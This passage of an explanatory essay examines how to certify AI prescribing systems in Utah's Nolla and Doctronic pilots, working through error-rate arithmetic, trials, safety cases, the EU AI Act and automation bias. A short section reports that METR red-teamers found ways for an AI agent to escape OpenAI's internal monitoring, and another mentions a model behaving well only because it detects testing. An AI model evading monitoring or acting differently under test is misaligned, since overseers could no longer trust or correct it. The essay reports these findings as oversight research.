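In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

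The AI's task is narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it treats only adults whose acne isn't severe, and only with medicines applied to the skin. It chooses from a list of preapproved treatments, using photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical information. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

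The pilot relies on output certification while a physician approves every prescription in advance. It moves to process certification once the AI issues prescriptions on its own, even while a physician still reads each one within a day, because the patient may already be using the cream by then.

Formally, though, the state does not certify the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), suspends certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI. The company remains liable for harm, and its terms of service may not limit that liability. In Craig's terms, the state declines to recommend the informant. But it does let patients and pharmacists rely on prescriptions that no clinician has checked, so it needs the same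 evidence as it would to certify the system.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already tried something similar with renewals. Since January 2026 a company called Doctronic has used an AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including some for diabetes and high blood pressure, at $4 per renewal. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) forbids the AI from starting a new drug or changing a treatment. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against an outside database. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician.

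Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when physicians approved every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

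This way of counting favours the AI. Suppose each physician would object to 70% of the unsafe renewals, and their judgements are independent. Both would object to only 49% of the unsafe renewals (0.7 × 0.7), so the other 51% would count as appropriate. But real physicians also object to some safe renewals, and a second opinion helps to correct those mistakes, so the 91% figure may understate the AI's performance.

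By the end of September, according to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests and its AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If they had reviewed 600, that would be a disagreement rate of about 2%, not an injury rate. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated none of its reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

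The physicians also judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need blood tests to be used safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents don't show whether the system can see test results, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A reviewer who sees only what the system saw has the same problem, unless she notices that information is missing and asks for it. In its *Policy Memorandum (2026)*, the state office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the AI's position with that of doctors who routinely renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if the aim is to match ordinary practice, but the missing test results are still just as important to the patient.

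Doctronic's AI also referred 28% of cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians thought 31% of its clinical referrals were overcautious. The state office welcomed this caution in a new system, but the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned system would be a new process type. Its extra approvals would be cases the old version would have referred, so the agreement rate for the old version's approvals wouldn't apply to them.

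### What 100 patients can show

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. By the same arithmetic that gave a limit of about 1% for 300 answers without an error, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 3%. For *n* prescriptions without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*:

| | Cases reviewed so far | Upper limit on the error rate if none was wrong |
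|---|---|---|
| Nolla, when advance approval ends | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, when full review ends | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, one group of medicines, when advance approval ends | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, the same group, when full review ends | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Sources differ on the details of both plans. ASCO AI in Oncology gives Nolla's second stage 500 patients of its own, which would make 600 in all and lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.5%. The difference for Doctronic is larger, because Fierce Healthcare describes its second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If physicians read only 100 of the 1,000 renewals in that phase and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate there would be about 3%, compared with 0.3% if they read them all.

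A clean record over 100 patients is weak evidence for ending advance approval. An AI that was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of achieving it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its chance of getting through 500 patients without an error would be less than 1%.

Nolla probably won't have a clean record anyway. If physicians disagree with 4% of its recommendations, which the company's own figure allows, there is less than a 2% chance that they will agree with all of the first 100. The state should decide which disagreements count as errors before it sees the results. A physician who thinks the patient doesn't have acne is reporting an error, but one who would have chosen a slightly different cream is only stating a preference. A single real error in 100 cases would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7%.

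The weekly sample provides less protection than it may seem to. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the sample has only an 18% chance of containing any error (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). The physician would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one. If the AI issued 500 prescriptions a week, it would have issued about 27 faulty ones by then. The sample is better at detecting a sudden failure. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of containing an error. Combining samples over time also helps, since 40 weeks without an error would suggest an error rate below about 0.4%, provided nothing had changed during that time.

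All these figures assume that every case has the same independent chance of error. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose 5% of Nolla's users have rosacea, a condition that can look like acne, and the AI makes most of its errors with them. The first 100 patients would include about five people with rosacea. Even if the AI treated all five correctly, its error rate for that group could be as high as 45%. After 500 patients, including about 25 with rosacea, it could still be as high as 11%, even if the AI had treated all 25 correctly.

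The figures also hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only 70%, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to just over 4%. Some errors she cannot notice at all. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, neither the AI nor the physician who reads the same form can know about it. Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. One of the physicians overseeing Nolla's pilot is the company's chief medical adviser. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the early figures for its pilot, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to look at the data.

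Finally, the patients and the model have to stay the same. The contract requires amendments to Nolla's plan to be in writing and signed by all parties, and an overseer would want that to include updates to the model. The first 100 patients receive the joint work of an AI and a physician, so if none of them comes to harm, that is a good record for the pair. The number of prescriptions the physician had to stop is better evidence of how the AI will do alone.

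An error rate of 0.6% is probably acceptable if an error means that a patient uses the wrong cream for a few weeks. It would be much more worrying for the heart failure drug on Doctronic's list. Physicians make mistakes too, and checking the AI's prescriptions doesn't show how often physicians would have been wrong about the same patients.

### Drug trials

A drug trial provides this kind of comparison. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results. Regulators can approve a drug on this evidence even if nobody knows how it works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism.

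This is close to process reliabilism, since it judges a treatment by how often it succeeds. A similar trial of Nolla's AI would assign some patients to the AI and others to a dermatologist, then compare their skin three months later. Errors that no reviewer could see in the paperwork, such as the undeclared allergy, would show up in the patients.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic as the table. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It accepts 100 patients followed for a year. If none of them has a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. But the guideline also calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total.

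Trials can still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. The painkiller Vioxx was on the market for five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A trial of an AI could also go out of date with every update to the model, whereas a drug company can't change tablets it has already sold.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

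Some risks can't be measured in a trial, because no responsible company would release a dangerous model to 500 people to see how often it caused a disaster. OpenAI has therefore introduced safety cases, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

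Safety cases resemble internalism, because people who believe a system is safe have to state reasons that others can examine. They fail when a premise is false and nobody questions it. A safety case for Nolla's AI might state that physicians check a sample every week, so they will quickly discover any errors. This sounds reasonable, so reviewers might accept it without working out the 18% figure that undermines it.

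Outside assessors can look for such mistakes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

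There is already evidence that such access is useful. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

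In the reliabilists' terms, assessors search for defeaters that the company has missed. Their reports are testimony for everyone else, and readers who can't inspect the models learn from these reports only if the assessors are competent and free to report what they find. Assessors can miss a problem that lies outside the agreed scope or comes from an assumption they share with the company. For example, both might trust a test in which the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

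### The EU's AI Act

European law gives more weight to how developers work. Under the AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. An AI that prescribed medicine would very probably count as a medical device, and an independent body would then have to examine it. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, providers carry out the assessment themselves. As adopted, the Act applies these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

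Examining a provider's procedures resembles Zagzebski's kind of virtue epistemology, in which good motives and careful conduct matter as well as success. It also draws on Durán's second type of reliability indicator, scientific practice. Careful procedures don't guarantee a good system, so the Act also requires tests and a suitable level of accuracy. But the provider has considerable freedom to choose what to measure, and one that chose overall accuracy could miss the patients with rosacea.

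The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These requirements are an internalist safeguard, since they depend on the overseer having her own reasons to accept or reject an output. With a few exceptions, the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A hospital could therefore give a physician the power to overrule the AI without checking whether she ever uses it.

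### A physician on every decision

Utah may soon define "meaningful review" by law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state published on 24 November for its 2027 legislative session. Review would be meaningful only if a licensed clinician judged each output for the particular patient before the patient received it, and had the power to change or reject it. This is almost exactly output certification. Checking a sample of outputs wouldn't count, and neither would checking them after patients had received them. Review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time to judge each one wouldn't count either.

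By this standard, Nolla's physicians provide meaningful review for only the first 100 patients. The draft would allow systems without such review only under a temporary agreement with the state, like those for the two pilots. It would also make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. These records would cover much of what a process certificate has to specify.

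The best argument for having a physician approve every decision is that she can stop an error before it does harm. She may also notice something that nobody asked about. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds their medical history or situation has changed. The board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after its launch, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

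Responsibility is also clearer when a physician decides. If she renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and insurance. With an automated renewal, five parties might share the blame, including the developer, the pharmacy and the patient, according to the article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The article also reports that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's later contract with Nolla forbids the company to limit its liability for harm in this way, so a regulator can solve part of this problem without a physician on every case.

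A physician who reviews an AI's answers may not catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Many of these radiologists could presumably have classified the images correctly without the suggestions. In reviews like this, what looks like output certification is often the reviewer accepting the machine's answer.

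Physicians may also have legal reasons to agree with an AI. In a study that Nonalgorithmic reports, 652 adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. When the story didn't mention an AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did. A radiologist who expects juries to do the same has a reason to accept the AI's flags even when she disagrees with them. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, 49% sided with the patient, so publishing a system's error rates might make it easier for reviewers to disagree with it.

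The order of work seems to matter too. In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Reading first also prevents the AI's suggestion from swaying the radiologist's initial reading. Nolla's reviewers could likewise choose a treatment from the photographs and answers before they see the AI's choice. Their agreement would then be much better evidence that the AI was right.

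Reviewing every prescription also takes a lot of time. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a physician catches 70% of its errors, she has to review about 143 prescriptions for each error she stops. At two minutes each, that is nearly five hours. As the AI becomes more accurate, stopping each error takes longer, and a larger share of her objections are mistaken. Five hours is worth spending to prevent a dangerous mistake with a heart drug. But if the drug is a mild acne cream, the physician would probably do more good by seeing patients with severe acne, whom the AI can't treat.

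Utah could let the AI prescribe alone for the kinds of patients it has already treated in large numbers, and keep requiring advance approval for kinds that were rare among the first 500.
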